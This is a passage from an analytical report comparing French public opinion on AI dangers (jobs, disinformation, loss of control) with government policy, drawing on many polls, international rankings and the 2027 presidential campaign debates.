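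The share of Britons who picked AI as a likely danger made a similar jump. It was only 5% in 2016 but rose by ten points in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous and prominent researchers warned of extinction (YouGov, 2023). If the events of September 2026 added ten points to French support for a pause, support in a quieter week would have been about 38%. This is only an illustration, because the French question was about policy, and answers about policy may respond less to the news than answers about likely dangers.

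News can also have a lasting effect on opinion. In the United States, about 17% picked AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2023 and 16% did so in August 2025, so worry did not fade with the headlines. News can also change some people's opinions but not others'. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed flat among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.

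The wish for oversight of AI, at least, is older than the September warnings. In the spring 2024 survey of 11 countries that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, support for an independent authority ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain. OpinionWay's French survey also came months before Amodei's call. Elabe interviewed people just before the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Some of its respondents might have cared more about French innovation two weeks later.

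### Who paid

A sponsor can influence a poll by choosing the questions, the possible answers and which results to publish, even if nobody tampers with the data. The clearest French example is the share of people who want to slow AI down. It was 13% in the Toluna Harris poll for Google and Euralia in May 2025, and 42%, including supporters of a pause, in OpinionWay's survey for CeSIA a year later.

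Opinion may have changed over that year, but the available answers probably matter more. About half of Google's respondents chose to combine AI development with strict regulation, an answer that suited cautious people who did not want Europe to fall behind. The question CeSIA published was only about speed, so cautious people who wanted strict rules at the current pace could only choose to keep the pace unchanged. Both questions are reasonable, but each gives its sponsor a useful headline.

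The regional council of Hauts-de-France had less at stake in the argument over extreme risks. French regions are responsible for high-school buildings and much vocational training, which may explain why Elabe asked about skills and education. It found that 68% expected mastery of AI to become a central skill and 75% wanted school lessons about AI's limits and biases. But a region that wants to attract employers might well prefer a question that offers a balance with innovation as one of the answers. Politico, as a news outlet, has an incentive to ask about the end of humanity, because finding that a majority fear it makes a good story.

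Selective publication is harder to spot than loaded wording. Google also paid for an Ipsos survey of about 21,000 people in 21 countries, including roughly 1,000 in France, and Ipsos (2026) describes the published tables as "some of the findings". YouGov discloses that it left 66 questions out of the American tables from August 2025. CeSIA left out half of the answers on the pace of AI. A result that disappoints its sponsor deserves more trust. By that standard, the most reliable number in Google's poll is the 11% who wanted massive investment with flexible rules.

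### A survey that would settle the matter

A better survey would ask the same questions, word for word, every few months. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center does something similar in the United States. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the answers of 1,330 people from February and March beside those of 1,320 people from June and July, under identical headings. The respondents come from a randomly recruited panel. A French series of this kind would show whether support for a pause fell back once the September warnings were no longer recent.

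The pollster should also split the sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. One version could offer only a pause or continued development, and another could add a moderate slowdown and the current pace. Any large difference between the groups' answers would come from the wording, even in an online quota sample, because both groups would share the panel's faults. Each version would need about 1,600 respondents to detect a five-point difference reliably, so a two-version test would cost more than most French polls on AI.

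The hardest part is stating the trade-offs fairly. Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, with its different scenarios for jobs and profits, is a good model. A French version could vary whether a pause includes every country, only the democracies, or France alone. Some versions could mention the growth the AI Commission expects, and others a specific chance of catastrophe, since continuing AI development could also do harm.

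If support for a pause stayed near half when every country joined but fell sharply when France acted alone, CeSIA could fairly claim a mandate for negotiation, but not for France to pause alone. If support fell sharply as soon as people heard about the lost growth, the government could reasonably argue that the public had not yet weighed a pause against growth. CeSIA and Google could pay for the survey together, agree on the wording in advance and commit to publishing every answer.

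## Whether the public fears the dangers the government plays down

French officials play down only some of the dangers of AI. The AI Commission took disinformation seriously, and France has had a law against false information during election campaigns since 2018. The Commission was much calmer about jobs and extinction. How far the public disagrees with the government therefore depends on which dangers people have in mind. People who mainly fear unemployment disagree with the government's economists, and may never have thought about extinction, but those who mainly fear fake news share the government's concern.

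### What people choose from a list

The most detailed French ranking of AI risks comes from *L’usage de l’intelligence artificielle par les Français* (2025), a poll Ipsos carried out for CESI, an engineering school. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people aged 18 to 75 online between 10 and 13 January 2025, with quotas for sex, age, occupation and region. It asked them for the main risks of using generative AI and let them tick as many as they liked.

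| Risk | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information | 49% |
| Human dependence on these technologies | 44% |
| Decline in people's thinking and skills | 44% |
| Use of false or unreliable data | 43% |
| No longer knowing what is real and what is AI-made | 43% |
| Jobs and occupations replaced or lost | 41% |
| Malicious use against individuals | 40% |
| Less creative and original art | 37% |
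| Collection of personal data, loss of privacy | 35% |
| Disregard for intellectual property | 33% |
| Environmental impact | 19% |
| More bias and discrimination | 14% |
| No risks | 6% |

False information ranked first, and jobs ranked sixth, only eight points behind. Ipsos puts the margin of error at 1.8 points or less, while the usual formula gives about three points for figures in the forties, so the risks ranked second to seventh are roughly level. Respondents who saw any risk ticked 4.7 on average, and most had several worries with no single dominant one.

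Three of the top five answers are about truth and the other two are about people's minds, so in January 2025 the French worried at least as much about chatbots' effects on knowledge and thinking as about their effects on employment. Few chose the environment, which suits the president's aim of building data centres quickly. Even fewer chose bias. The AI Commission listed stereotypes among AI's present harms, so officials may worry about bias more than the public does.

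The list had no item about extinction, weapons or loss of control, and the question was about using generative AI, which suggests today's chatbots. The closest item was dependence, but a person who ticked it may have been thinking of pupils who can't write an essay without ChatGPT. So the ranking can't show that the French fear fake news more than catastrophe.

Questions about one danger at a time don't show how the public ranks the dangers either. In June 2023, Lévy and colleagues found that 85% of respondents were concerned about AI spreading fake news and 82% agreed that AI could eliminate jobs. In CeSIA's survey three years later, the figures for AI-assisted weapons and loss of control were only a little lower.

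### Decisions people won't leave to AI

In October 2025, IE University asked people in ten countries what they would let AI do. The French were among the most reluctant. In France, 85.3% wanted their child to learn only from human teachers, without AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. Only 13.7% would let an AI manage their savings or investments. Across the ten countries, 90% preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss, with at least 84% saying so in each country.

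Most of these questions offered only two answers, which probably exaggerates the refusal. When Cluster17 let people say that AI in education was neither an opportunity nor a threat, about a quarter did. One of IE University's questions did offer a middle answer, but three-quarters of the French (75.3%) still said they would trust an informational video less if they knew AI had made it, against 23% who would trust it just as much. The French were more suspicious than people in any other country surveyed, and their answer fits the Ipsos ranking, in which false information came first.

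The French sample is small, so each figure could be off by four or five points, but the results are so one-sided that this hardly matters.

This reluctance may also explain part of the fear of losing control. CeSIA's question mentioned "certain AI systems", so some respondents may have thought of an algorithm that refuses a loan, and others of a machine that its makers can't switch off. Human oversight of individual decisions would satisfy the first group but do little to reassure the second.

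### The fear for jobs

Fear for jobs in France predates generative AI. For Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), the pollster Verian interviewed 26,415 people in all 27 EU countries from 25 April to 22 May 2024. Of those, 66% agreed that robots and AI would make more jobs disappear than they would create, and 27% disagreed. The share who agreed had fallen by eight percentage points since March 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It fell in France and in every other country except Belgium and Slovakia.

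The French were more pessimistic than most Europeans in 2024. Among them, 42% "totally" agreed, compared with about 30% across the EU, and only Cyprus, Greece and Spain had a higher share. But respondents may not have been thinking of chatbots, because interviewers had shortly before explained what a robot was with examples that included automatic supermarket tills. People could have agreed simply because they had seen machines replace cashiers.

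People can expect AI to destroy jobs and still like having it at work. In the same survey, 62% of Europeans and 53% of the French had a positive view of robots and AI in the workplace. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) put the positive finding in its headline. It came out two days after the Paris summit, when a headline about job losses would have been less welcome.

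The first detailed French poll on the subject after ChatGPT's release suggests that many of the French expected AI to make companies richer at their staff's expense. Toluna Harris surveyed 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 for AEF, a news agency for professionals, from 16 to 19 June 2023. Lévy and colleagues found that 51% saw AI as more of a danger for the world of work and 37% as more of an opportunity. They also found that 61% saw an opportunity for employers and 57% saw a danger for employees. People who hold both views can believe in the growth that the government promises and also in the job losses that it doubts.

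They were less worried about their own careers, where 38% saw a danger, 31% an opportunity and 31% neither. People who had used AI at work were more hopeful about its benefits, and 80% of them thought it could lead to new skills and occupations. But they were about as likely as those who had not used it to agree that AI could eliminate jobs (80% against 82%).

French opinion of AI looks much more negative in IE University's October 2025 survey, where 67% of the French said AI was more likely to threaten people's jobs and income than to make their lives easier at work. The average across the ten countries surveyed was 45%, and no other country exceeded 51%.

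The missing middle answer explains some of the difference. If Toluna Harris had made its undecided respondents choose in 2023, and they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, about 55% would have seen a danger for their own career. The remaining 12 points could reflect a real change, undecided people who lean towards fear when pressed, or chance variation in a small sample. The two pollsters' questions were also not quite equivalent, since a job can become easier and less secure at the same time.

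In the Baromètre du numérique 2025, an official survey of digital habits, 62% of the French thought that AI put jobs at risk. The French Treasury cites this figure in its note *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026).

| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toluna Harris for AEF, June 2023 | French, 18–65 | Danger or opportunity for the world of work | 51% | 37% |
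| Toluna Harris for AEF, June 2023 | French, 18–65 | Danger or opportunity for own career | 38% | 31% |
| Eurobarometer, April–May 2024 | EU | More jobs destroyed than created | 66% | 27% |
| Baromètre du numérique, 2025 | French | AI puts jobs at risk | 62% | |
| IE University, October 2025 | French | Threat to own job and income, or easier work | 67% | 33% |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in the table however the question is worded. None of the questions repeats an earlier one, so the table can't show whether fear has grown since 2023.

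French employees may be more optimistic about AI than the country as a whole. Ducellier (2026), in *Les employés français plutôt optimistes face à l'IA*, reported in October on a study that found them fairly optimistic, especially the youngest. Employees who already work with AI see what it does for them, which gives them more reason for optimism than someone looking for a first job.

### What has happened to employment so far

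The Treasury's economists found no clear effect of AI on the total number of jobs. They compared five recent studies from the United States, Britain, other European countries and elsewhere. Three found no effect, one found either no effect or a small positive one, and the British study found a negative effect. All five used data ending in 2025 or earlier, and the economists warn that the studies mostly measure what AI can do now.

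According to Chopard and colleagues, whether new hiring makes up for the tasks AI takes over depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. People buy much more software when it gets cheaper, so programmers could gain from the automation of their own work, but a town doesn't hire more firefighters when each one costs less.

Like the AI Commission, the Treasury's economists accept that companies that adopt AI tend to hire, but add that their competitors may lose jobs. They also suggest that companies exaggerate AI's role in some layoffs. In one American survey, 59% of companies admitted to blaming AI for hiring freezes, presumably because that sounds better than blaming weak sales.

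The clearest warning signs concern young people. Employment in the French computing and information services sector fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Job losses among people under 30 lowered the total by 3.8 points, partly offset by slight gains in older age groups. In the United States, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025.

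Later French figures are consistent with this. Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) reported in November that nobody had measured mass layoffs in France, but that young people were getting 28% fewer permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations.

AI may not be the main cause of the fall in youth employment. INSEE, the national statistics institute, found no causal link between the two. Unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026, but young people suffer first in a weak economy because many have temporary contracts. Still, if a company uses AI instead of hiring a junior analyst, the lost job won't appear in layoff counts.

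The public's expectations about whom AI will hurt don't quite match this evidence. In IE University's survey, 56.7% of the French thought AI was more likely to replace low-skilled jobs than high-skilled ones. According to the Treasury note, cognitive work is the most exposed and physical work the least, at least until robots improve. Secretaries and telemarketers are at high risk, but so are entry-level jobs in some graduate careers. Respondents to the 2023 poll came closer. They thought office and clerical staff were the most threatened (55%), followed by teachers, civil servants and journalists, and ranked manual workers lower, at 44%.

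The Treasury's economists think the most likely long-term outcome is "creative destruction", in which new jobs replace old ones. They point out that 60% of today's workers have jobs that did not exist in 1940, and that a 2013 forecast that put 47% of American jobs at risk did not come true. This is a reasonable argument from history, but it assumes that AI will leave people new work to do, as electricity and the internet did. The economists admit in their note that a massive replacement of workers "remains a possibility" if AI agents and robots spread widely. They also cite a French estimate that generative AI could automate 3.8% of the content of work today and 16.3% within two to five years.

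Some experts outside the government hold views closer to the public's. The Institut Jacques Delors (2026), a Paris think tank on European affairs, warned in a June study of a possible "tsunami" for office jobs from 2028. It described more than 300 million jobs worldwide as vulnerable to automation in the short term and expected 150 to 200 million new ones. A vulnerable job may survive, so subtracting one number from the other would overstate the loss. Even so, these figures probably make it hard to call the 66% irrational.

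The evidence so far is compatible with both a difficult transition and a lasting loss of jobs, so neither side can prove its case yet. Most of the public is predicting whether AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, while the Treasury's data cover the past.

### How job losses change the demand for rules

In the 11-country experiment that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, demand for strict workplace rules fell sharply when AI also created jobs. The 24,493 respondents came from France, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, Sweden, South Korea, Britain and the United States, with about 2,200 in each country if the researchers divided them evenly.

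The researchers presented scenarios in which AI entered the workplace and measured how strictly people wanted the state to regulate AI. The scenarios varied in whether jobs disappeared, whether new jobs also appeared, and whether companies made extra profit. If the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the differences in the answers come from the scenarios.

People wanted the strictest rules when jobs disappeared and companies gained nothing. This is a little surprising, because one might expect the most anger when shareholders profit from layoffs. Perhaps a loss that benefits nobody looks pointless, while profits at least leave something to tax or invest. The experiment can't show why people preferred this.

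The 2023 Toluna Harris results suggest that the French expect something like the scenario where jobs go and profits rise, since most foresaw gains for employers and danger for employees. Yet 69% also agreed that AI could help to develop new skills and occupations. Most people seem to doubt that the gains will make up for the losses. A credible forecast could therefore change minds, but the AI Commission has already published an optimistic one, and in October 2025 two-thirds of the French still saw a threat to their income.

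The experiment also helps to explain why opinion on AI rules doesn't follow party lines closely. Left-wing respondents generally wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but Sacchi and Buzzelli report that the scenario mattered more than ideology. They also report that radical-right voters reacted to job losses as strongly as anyone. In France, some National Rally voters moved towards favouring the free development of AI between 2023 and 2025. If the experiment is a good guide, a wave of layoffs could move them back towards supporting stricter rules.

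Sacchi and Buzzelli want labour-friendly regulation, and their article presents the findings as an opportunity for progressives. That conclusion is political, and a government that preferred creating jobs to writing rules could use the same data equally well to support its position.

### Where the public and the government differ most

The public and the government agree that false information is a danger. The AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, and IE University found that 86% of people in the ten countries it surveyed wanted labels on AI-generated voices and images in apps, videos and advertisements. People may find enforcement too weak, but no French minister denies that disinformation exists.

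The public also agrees with members of the elite such as Macron and Mensch about dependence on foreign technology, though this gets less attention because few polls list it as a danger. In the 2023 poll, 53% saw AI as a danger to France's place in the world economy because it could make the country dependent on the United States and China, while 41% thought it could strengthen France's position. In October 2025, 78.7% of the French wanted sensitive public data stored only on servers in Europe.

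Agreement on the danger doesn't extend to public spending on AI. Only 21% of the French wanted Europe to spend more on AI to stay competitive, while the rest wanted public money to go to other priorities such as education and health. Few policies would win much support against health and education, but German respondents had the same choice and 40% favoured spending more on AI.

The public and the elite differ most in their beliefs about jobs. Both want to protect employment, but most of the public sees AI as the threat to it. The Treasury note concludes that France must invest in AI to stay competitive and so protect employment, which means its economists see slow adoption as the greater threat. More regulation of the most advanced models wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because even perfectly safe software can replace an accountant.

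The government's remedy for job losses is training, which participants in the AI Commission's consultation also wanted, but delivery is weak. According to Ducellier, between a fifth and a third of employees under 45 have had no training in AI, and half have no clear instructions about what to do with it. Even if the economy recovers every lost job, a slow transition could reduce the gains from automation. The Treasury note cites a simulation of the spread of robots in France in which workers' slow movement into new occupations eliminated 40% of the economic benefit.

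A more practical disagreement, separate from the question of extinction, is over what AI may decide at work. In the Eurobarometer survey, 78% of Europeans were concerned about employers using digital technologies to dismiss workers automatically, and 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decisions in the workplace. Only 41% of the French believed that robots and AI could make accurate decisions at work, the second-lowest share in the EU after Finland. Yet France backed the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, which postpones rules of this kind for hiring software.

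The comparison is less clear for extreme risks. In the Public First poll that Loupia reported, only about a third of the French saw more than a moderate risk of destruction, compared with the two-thirds who see a threat to their job and income. By that measure, the gap between the public and the government is narrower on extinction than on jobs. Measured by what the government has done, it may be wider. Officials have responded to fears about jobs with forecasts, training schemes and a Treasury study, but to fears of losing control mainly with a testing network that can't keep a model off the market. None of these polls listed false information, jobs and extinction together, so nobody yet knows which of them the French most want the government to deal with first.

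## Whether the gap is larger in France than elsewhere

The gap between public and elite opinion is probably larger in France than in Germany, but on regulation it looks smaller than in Britain or the United States. The French worry about AI more than people in most of the world, but about as much as people in other Western countries, and their government's policy is close to Germany's. They stand out for their distrust of AI systems, their lack of confidence in the state to oversee them, and their pessimism about AI's effect on the economy.

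### Where France ranks

YouGov questioned almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries in August, September and December 2025. One question was "in general, how positive or negative do you feel about artificial intelligence". In their write-up of the results, English, Posthofen and colleagues report that the French leaned slightly negative, as did the Australians. Britons and Americans were much more negative, while 37% of Spaniards were positive and 20% negative.

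YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares four English-speaking countries with France, Denmark, Germany, Italy and Spain. It puts France in the less worried group, but the French were the least positive of the five Western European publics about AI's benefits relative to its risks. They were split, 31% to 27%, while the other four favoured the benefits by at least 11 points.

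Ipsos's 2025 AI Monitor showed a similar pattern in whether products and services that use AI make people nervous or excited. People in English-speaking countries were the most nervous, and Europeans were less nervous but not especially excited.

Ipsos surveyed people in 21 countries for Google from 22 September to 10 October 2025. It asked them "When you think about AI, are you more…?", with four answers ranging from excited about the possibilities to concerned about the risks. In France, 57% chose one of the two answers on the concerned side.

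The table ranks countries from most to least worried, distrustful or in favour of regulation. The first two rows give the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones.

| Survey | Subject | France | Lowest rank | Highest rank | France's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | AI's effect on society | −13 | +20 (Spain) | −23 (Britain, United States) | 3rd of 11 |
| English and colleagues | AI's effect on the economy | −14 | +18 (Spain) | −14 (France) | 1st of 11 |
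| Ipsos | More concerned than excited | 57% | 20% (Nigeria) | 66% (United States) | 3rd of 21 |
| Ipsos | Little or no trust in AI to give accurate information | 66% | 7% (Nigeria) | 66% (France) | 1st of 21 |
| Ipsos | "Distrusting" about AI in five years | 48% | 3% (Nigeria) | 48% (France) | 1st of 21 |
| Ipsos | "Scared" about AI in five years | 24% | 9% (India) | 30% (United States) | Joint 5th of 21 |
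| Ipsos | Technology companies are introducing AI irresponsibly | 48% | 23% (Nigeria) | 59% (Canada) | 7th of 21 |
| Ipsos | Protecting industries through regulation matters more than innovation | 35% | 29% (Nigeria) | 54% (India) | 15th of 21 |

France's third place for concern is uncertain, because seven other countries, including Ireland, Britain, Japan and Germany, are within four points of it, and the margin of error for a difference between two samples of 1,000 is about four points. Only the Americans and Canadians were clearly more concerned than the French.

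The French rank higher for distrust than for fear. Ipsos asked people how they felt about AI in five years' time and let them choose up to three emotions. Twice as many French respondents chose "distrusting" as "scared", while 36% of Americans chose "distrusting" and 30% chose "scared". Translation may explain part of this, since a word for distrust can sound stronger in one language than in another. But on a question that did not depend on that word, the French also trusted AI's answers least.

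A person can distrust AI without thinking it dangerous. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answers, for example, may just not use it. In France, 39% of people said they would not be open to using AI more even if they grew more confident about how to use it, the highest share of the 21 countries. Yet 63% thought society as a whole was likely to benefit from AI.

Google's survey, in the last row of the table, asked people to choose between "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI" and advances in science and medicine, and 65% of the French chose the advances. YouGov offered different alternatives, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict its finding that majorities everywhere put regulation first. Medicine is the field where the French have the highest hopes for AI, so the result is little evidence of whether they want safety rules, though it does count against the idea that they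 are hostile to innovation.

The international rankings also depend on how Ipsos found its respondents. In the United States it used a randomly recruited panel, and elsewhere it used ordinary panels and other sources, all online. In Nigeria or India, people who answer online surveys are probably richer and more comfortable with technology than their compatriots, which would exaggerate the difference between those countries and France. Comparisons between France and its neighbours are more reliable.

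Even self-reported knowledge varies with the survey. Ipsos found that 27% of the French said they knew nothing at all about AI tools, the highest share of the 21 countries, and only 25% said they knew some or a lot. In the YouGov data, 66% said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI. People may feel well informed about AI as a news subject but ignorant about how to use AI tools.

### A worried West

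In the largest surveys of 2026, worry about AI was concentrated in rich Western countries, though France's rank is not yet clear. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for Microsoft between April and July. In that survey, 74% of Americans felt worried about AI, as did 64% of Canadians who had heard of it. However, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

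*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's own account, also describes high worry in Western countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry, but that he had not yet seen results for France or Germany. France was level with Ireland and Britain for concern in Google's survey, so it would be surprising if the French were much less worried than the Irish or British in Gallup's.

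Another 37-country survey, by the Pew Research Center, also found that concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). French fears about employment are therefore part of a much wider pattern, although they are stronger than in most of Europe.

For its *Radar Pulse* poll, the communications consultancy FGS Global surveyed 7,052 people in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada, the United States and Japan. Overall, 63% thought AI safety should take precedence over the global AI race. FGS's summary gives no French figure, but it describes the view as equally firm in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan, which suggests that France is not an exception.

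After hearing about AI's practical benefits, 37% of FGS's respondents became more positive about AI. The share was 46% in the United States and 44% in Germany. If the seven national samples were equal in size, the average across the other five countries, including France, was about 34%. The French may therefore be harder to persuade than the Germans, although one of the other four countries could have lowered the average. FGS advises companies on how to win this debate, so it benefits from finding that the public is worried but persuadable. In *L'IA a gagné les marchés* (2026), FGS partner Camille Putois tells French readers that rejection of AI is taking root and that politicians, once more favourable, are changing their minds too.

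Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes on three questions. They used a survey of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, including France. The questions covered driverless cars, robotic surgery and how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. On the jobs question, the average across countries was about 60% worried, with about 43% in Finland and 82% in the Philippines.

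That result is compatible with large differences between national averages. In the usual version of the model that Bautista and colleagues used, the share of variation between countries is

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ is the standard deviation between countries on the model's scale. A share of 6% gives a σ of about 0.46. If the average country has 60% worried, a country one standard deviation above it has about 70%, and a country one standard deviation below has about 49%. France could be 10 points more worried than average, and a French manager and a French cashier could still disagree more than the average French person and the average Dane.

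### Distrust and general pessimism

The French are gloomy about much besides AI. In Ipsos's monthly survey *What Worries the World*, France has regularly been among the countries where the fewest people think their country is heading in the right direction. In 2018, the Wellcome Trust's survey of more than 140 countries found that a third of the French disagreed that vaccines were safe, the highest share of any country surveyed. In the YouGov data, 63% of the French thought the rules on social media were too relaxed, slightly more than in Britain and well above the 48% in the United States.

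French distrust is selective, however. Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA : à qui les Français font-ils confiance ?* (2026) reports a survey of trust in 31 countries. In France, 70% of people rated doctors favourably and 63% scientists, far above the world average. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, got 15%, politicians 8% and influencers 6%. General pessimism can't explain why the French trust doctors more than other nations do. It may matter more that AI reaches the public through companies and politicians.

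Google's survey measured confidence in each country's government "to oversee the development of AI in the best interest of the public". In France, 71% had little or no confidence, the highest share of the 21 countries, followed by 66% in the United States. The average was 43%, and the lowest share was 5% in the United Arab Emirates. The French had more confidence in technology companies, with 46% expressing little or none. Low confidence in the government is a problem for both sides of the French debate, because the government will struggle to reassure people who don't trust it to oversee AI, and CeSIA wants public authorities to do more of that overseeing.

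People in countries with less confidence in government tend to be more concerned about AI, as we would expect if distrust produces worry. Across the 21 countries, the correlation between low confidence and concern is about 0.73, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A straight line fitted to the data predicts that 61% of the French would be concerned, slightly more than the actual 57%, so the French are no more worried than their distrust of government would suggest.

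The correlation is much weaker, about 0.24, among the eight European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. Canadians are almost as concerned as Americans, although only 47% lack confidence in their government. Most of the overall correlation comes from the contrast between these eleven countries and others such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which differ from them in many other ways. The confidence question was also about AI, so people who were worried about AI may have reported less confidence in their government for that reason.

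Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault a different link between AI and the national mood. In Gallup's survey, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. He thought people who already live with a lot of stress might react more negatively to AI, although he could not separate that effect from feelings about AI itself. A similar effect is plausible in France, and it would be strongest on subjects the French were already gloomy about.

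The French results partly fit that explanation. France came last of the 11 countries on AI's effect on the economy, and IE University found the French much more likely than other Europeans to see AI as a threat to their jobs and income. But the French were less negative than Britons and Americans about AI's effect on society, and 47% of them were negative about its effect on news and the media, compared with 57% of Britons and 51% of Germans. If general pessimism fully explained the French results, France should have come last on these questions too.

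French views on extinction were close to American views in Public First's poll, and the French are about as undecided on AI as the other continental publics Dessewffy describes. Economic pessimism therefore better explains French fears about growth and work, and distrust of institutions better explains French doubts about who will control AI. Neither explains much about French views on extreme risks, which are similar to those elsewhere.

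### Four governments

British ministers have spoken more plainly than French ministers about extreme risks from AI. In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. His government then turned a task force with £100 million of initial funding into an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. France created its own institute, INESIA, more than a year later.

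Britain also put growth first under Labour. The government's AI plan of January 2025 focused mainly on computing capacity and adoption, and a month later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain still has no general law on AI. It refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because it found the text too weak on national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of safety.

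The United States has changed course more sharply. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and no French leader rejected the subject so openly.

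The US government was tougher on AI in 2026 than Vance's speech suggested. Its June order against Anthropic was a stronger intervention against a leading AI company than anything the French government has attempted, though it was not about loss of control. Begeek also reported in September that talks between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, included AI safety.

Germany is the closest match for France. The two governments took the same positions during the negotiations on the AI Act, and both have since pushed for simpler rules. The Act limits what either can do alone, because the European Commission, not national governments, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. France has been more conspicuous, partly because it has Mistral to promote and partly because it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series that began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit.

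Since French and German policies are so similar, the difference in the gap comes mostly from public opinion. Public First found the French more likely than the Germans to see at least a moderate risk of extinction, and Google's survey found them less confident in their government's oversight. Both differences point to a larger gap in France. But the two countries were only four points apart on the broad question of whether people were concerned or excited.

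The gap on regulation is smaller in France than in Britain or the United States. English and colleagues found that 78% of Britons and 71% of Americans preferred effective regulation to free development, and neither country has a general AI law. Most French people also preferred regulation, but France already has the AI Act. The French were also less willing than Britons to confront the American government over technology. When YouGov asked whether the EU should enforce its rules on large technology companies at the risk of angering Trump, 53% of the French said yes and 17% preferred a softer approach. On the equivalent question about British rules, Britons chose enforcement by 75% to 9%.

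## Why the gap drew little political attention

By December 2026, AI was one of the main subjects of the 2027 French presidential campaign, but the candidates mostly discussed jobs, the civil service and dependence on American companies. They said much less about extreme risks, although a majority of the French see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

### What the candidates talked about

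On 27 August 2026, seven candidates held the first big debate of the campaign at the summer conference of Medef, the employers' federation. RTL's *La droite à domicile* (2026) lists the subjects as pensions, wages, debt and ecology. On 25 September, the news channel BFMTV broadcast a two-hour debate from Marseille, which AgoraVox's *Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle depuis le festival AIM* (2026) describes as the first presidential debate devoted to AI. On 4 December, BFMTV and CNN brought five candidates together in Paris to discuss AI for almost two hours.

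The second AI debate also had more important speakers than the first. BFMTV announced eight politicians for the first debate, in Marseille, according to NewsTele's *BFMTV diffusera « Le grand débat IA de la Présidentielle » vendredi* (2026). Programmes 2027's *Les grandes questions* compares the programmes of 12 candidates, and only one of the eight, the centre-left Raphaël Glucksmann, is among them. In Paris he faced four other candidates, Marine Le Pen, Édouard Philippe, Gabriel Attal and Bruno Retailleau.

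Attention to AI therefore rose after September, but the warnings from the heads of the AI companies may not have been the main reason. The Marseille debate was part of AIM, an AI event in its fourth year, so the organisers had probably planned it before Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the parliamentary television channel's account of the December debate, notes that single-theme debates are becoming a habit in this campaign.

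Candidates vary widely in how much they have written about AI. L'Internaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie…* (2026) counts 56 pages in Retailleau's programme and a full chapter each in Philippe's and Attal's. The other candidates, including Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left, had only made occasional statements or proposed a few measures. Retailleau, Philippe and Attal all served as ministers under Macron. The right and centre mainly want investment in AI and fewer civil servants, so the length of these three candidates' proposals reflects what they expect from AI rather than how much they worry about it.

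| Debate | Speakers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Medef, 27 August | Seven candidates | Pensions, wages, debt, ecology |
| Marseille, 25 September | Eight politicians, including one candidate | Jobs, health, education, sovereignty |
| Paris, 4 December | Five candidates | Civil service, welfare funding, sovereignty, EU rules |

Loss of control was not a main subject of any of these debates. A candidate may still have mentioned it, since a summary of a two-hour discussion leaves things out.

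Two speakers in Marseille did ask for more caution. *IA* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Regards, reports that the Socialist Olivier Faure wanted to treat AI like the climate, with an international scientific panel, regular conferences to agree on common rules, and an authority able to assess the risks of AI systems. Manuel Bompard of La France insoumise, Mélenchon's party, also called for international rules. He complained that France was not taking part in a United Nations working group of about twenty countries.

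Faure's proposals are less ambitious than they sound. The International AI Safety Report already does part of the work of a scientific panel, governments have held AI summits since 2023, and INESIA can already test models. An authority with the power to ban a dangerous model would be a real change, but Regards does not report that Faure asked for one. Even one of the most cautious speakers in Marseille was therefore fairly close to existing French policy.

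At least seven explanations for the lack of political attention are plausible, but some have better evidence than others. The best supported is that parties had little to gain by raising the subject.

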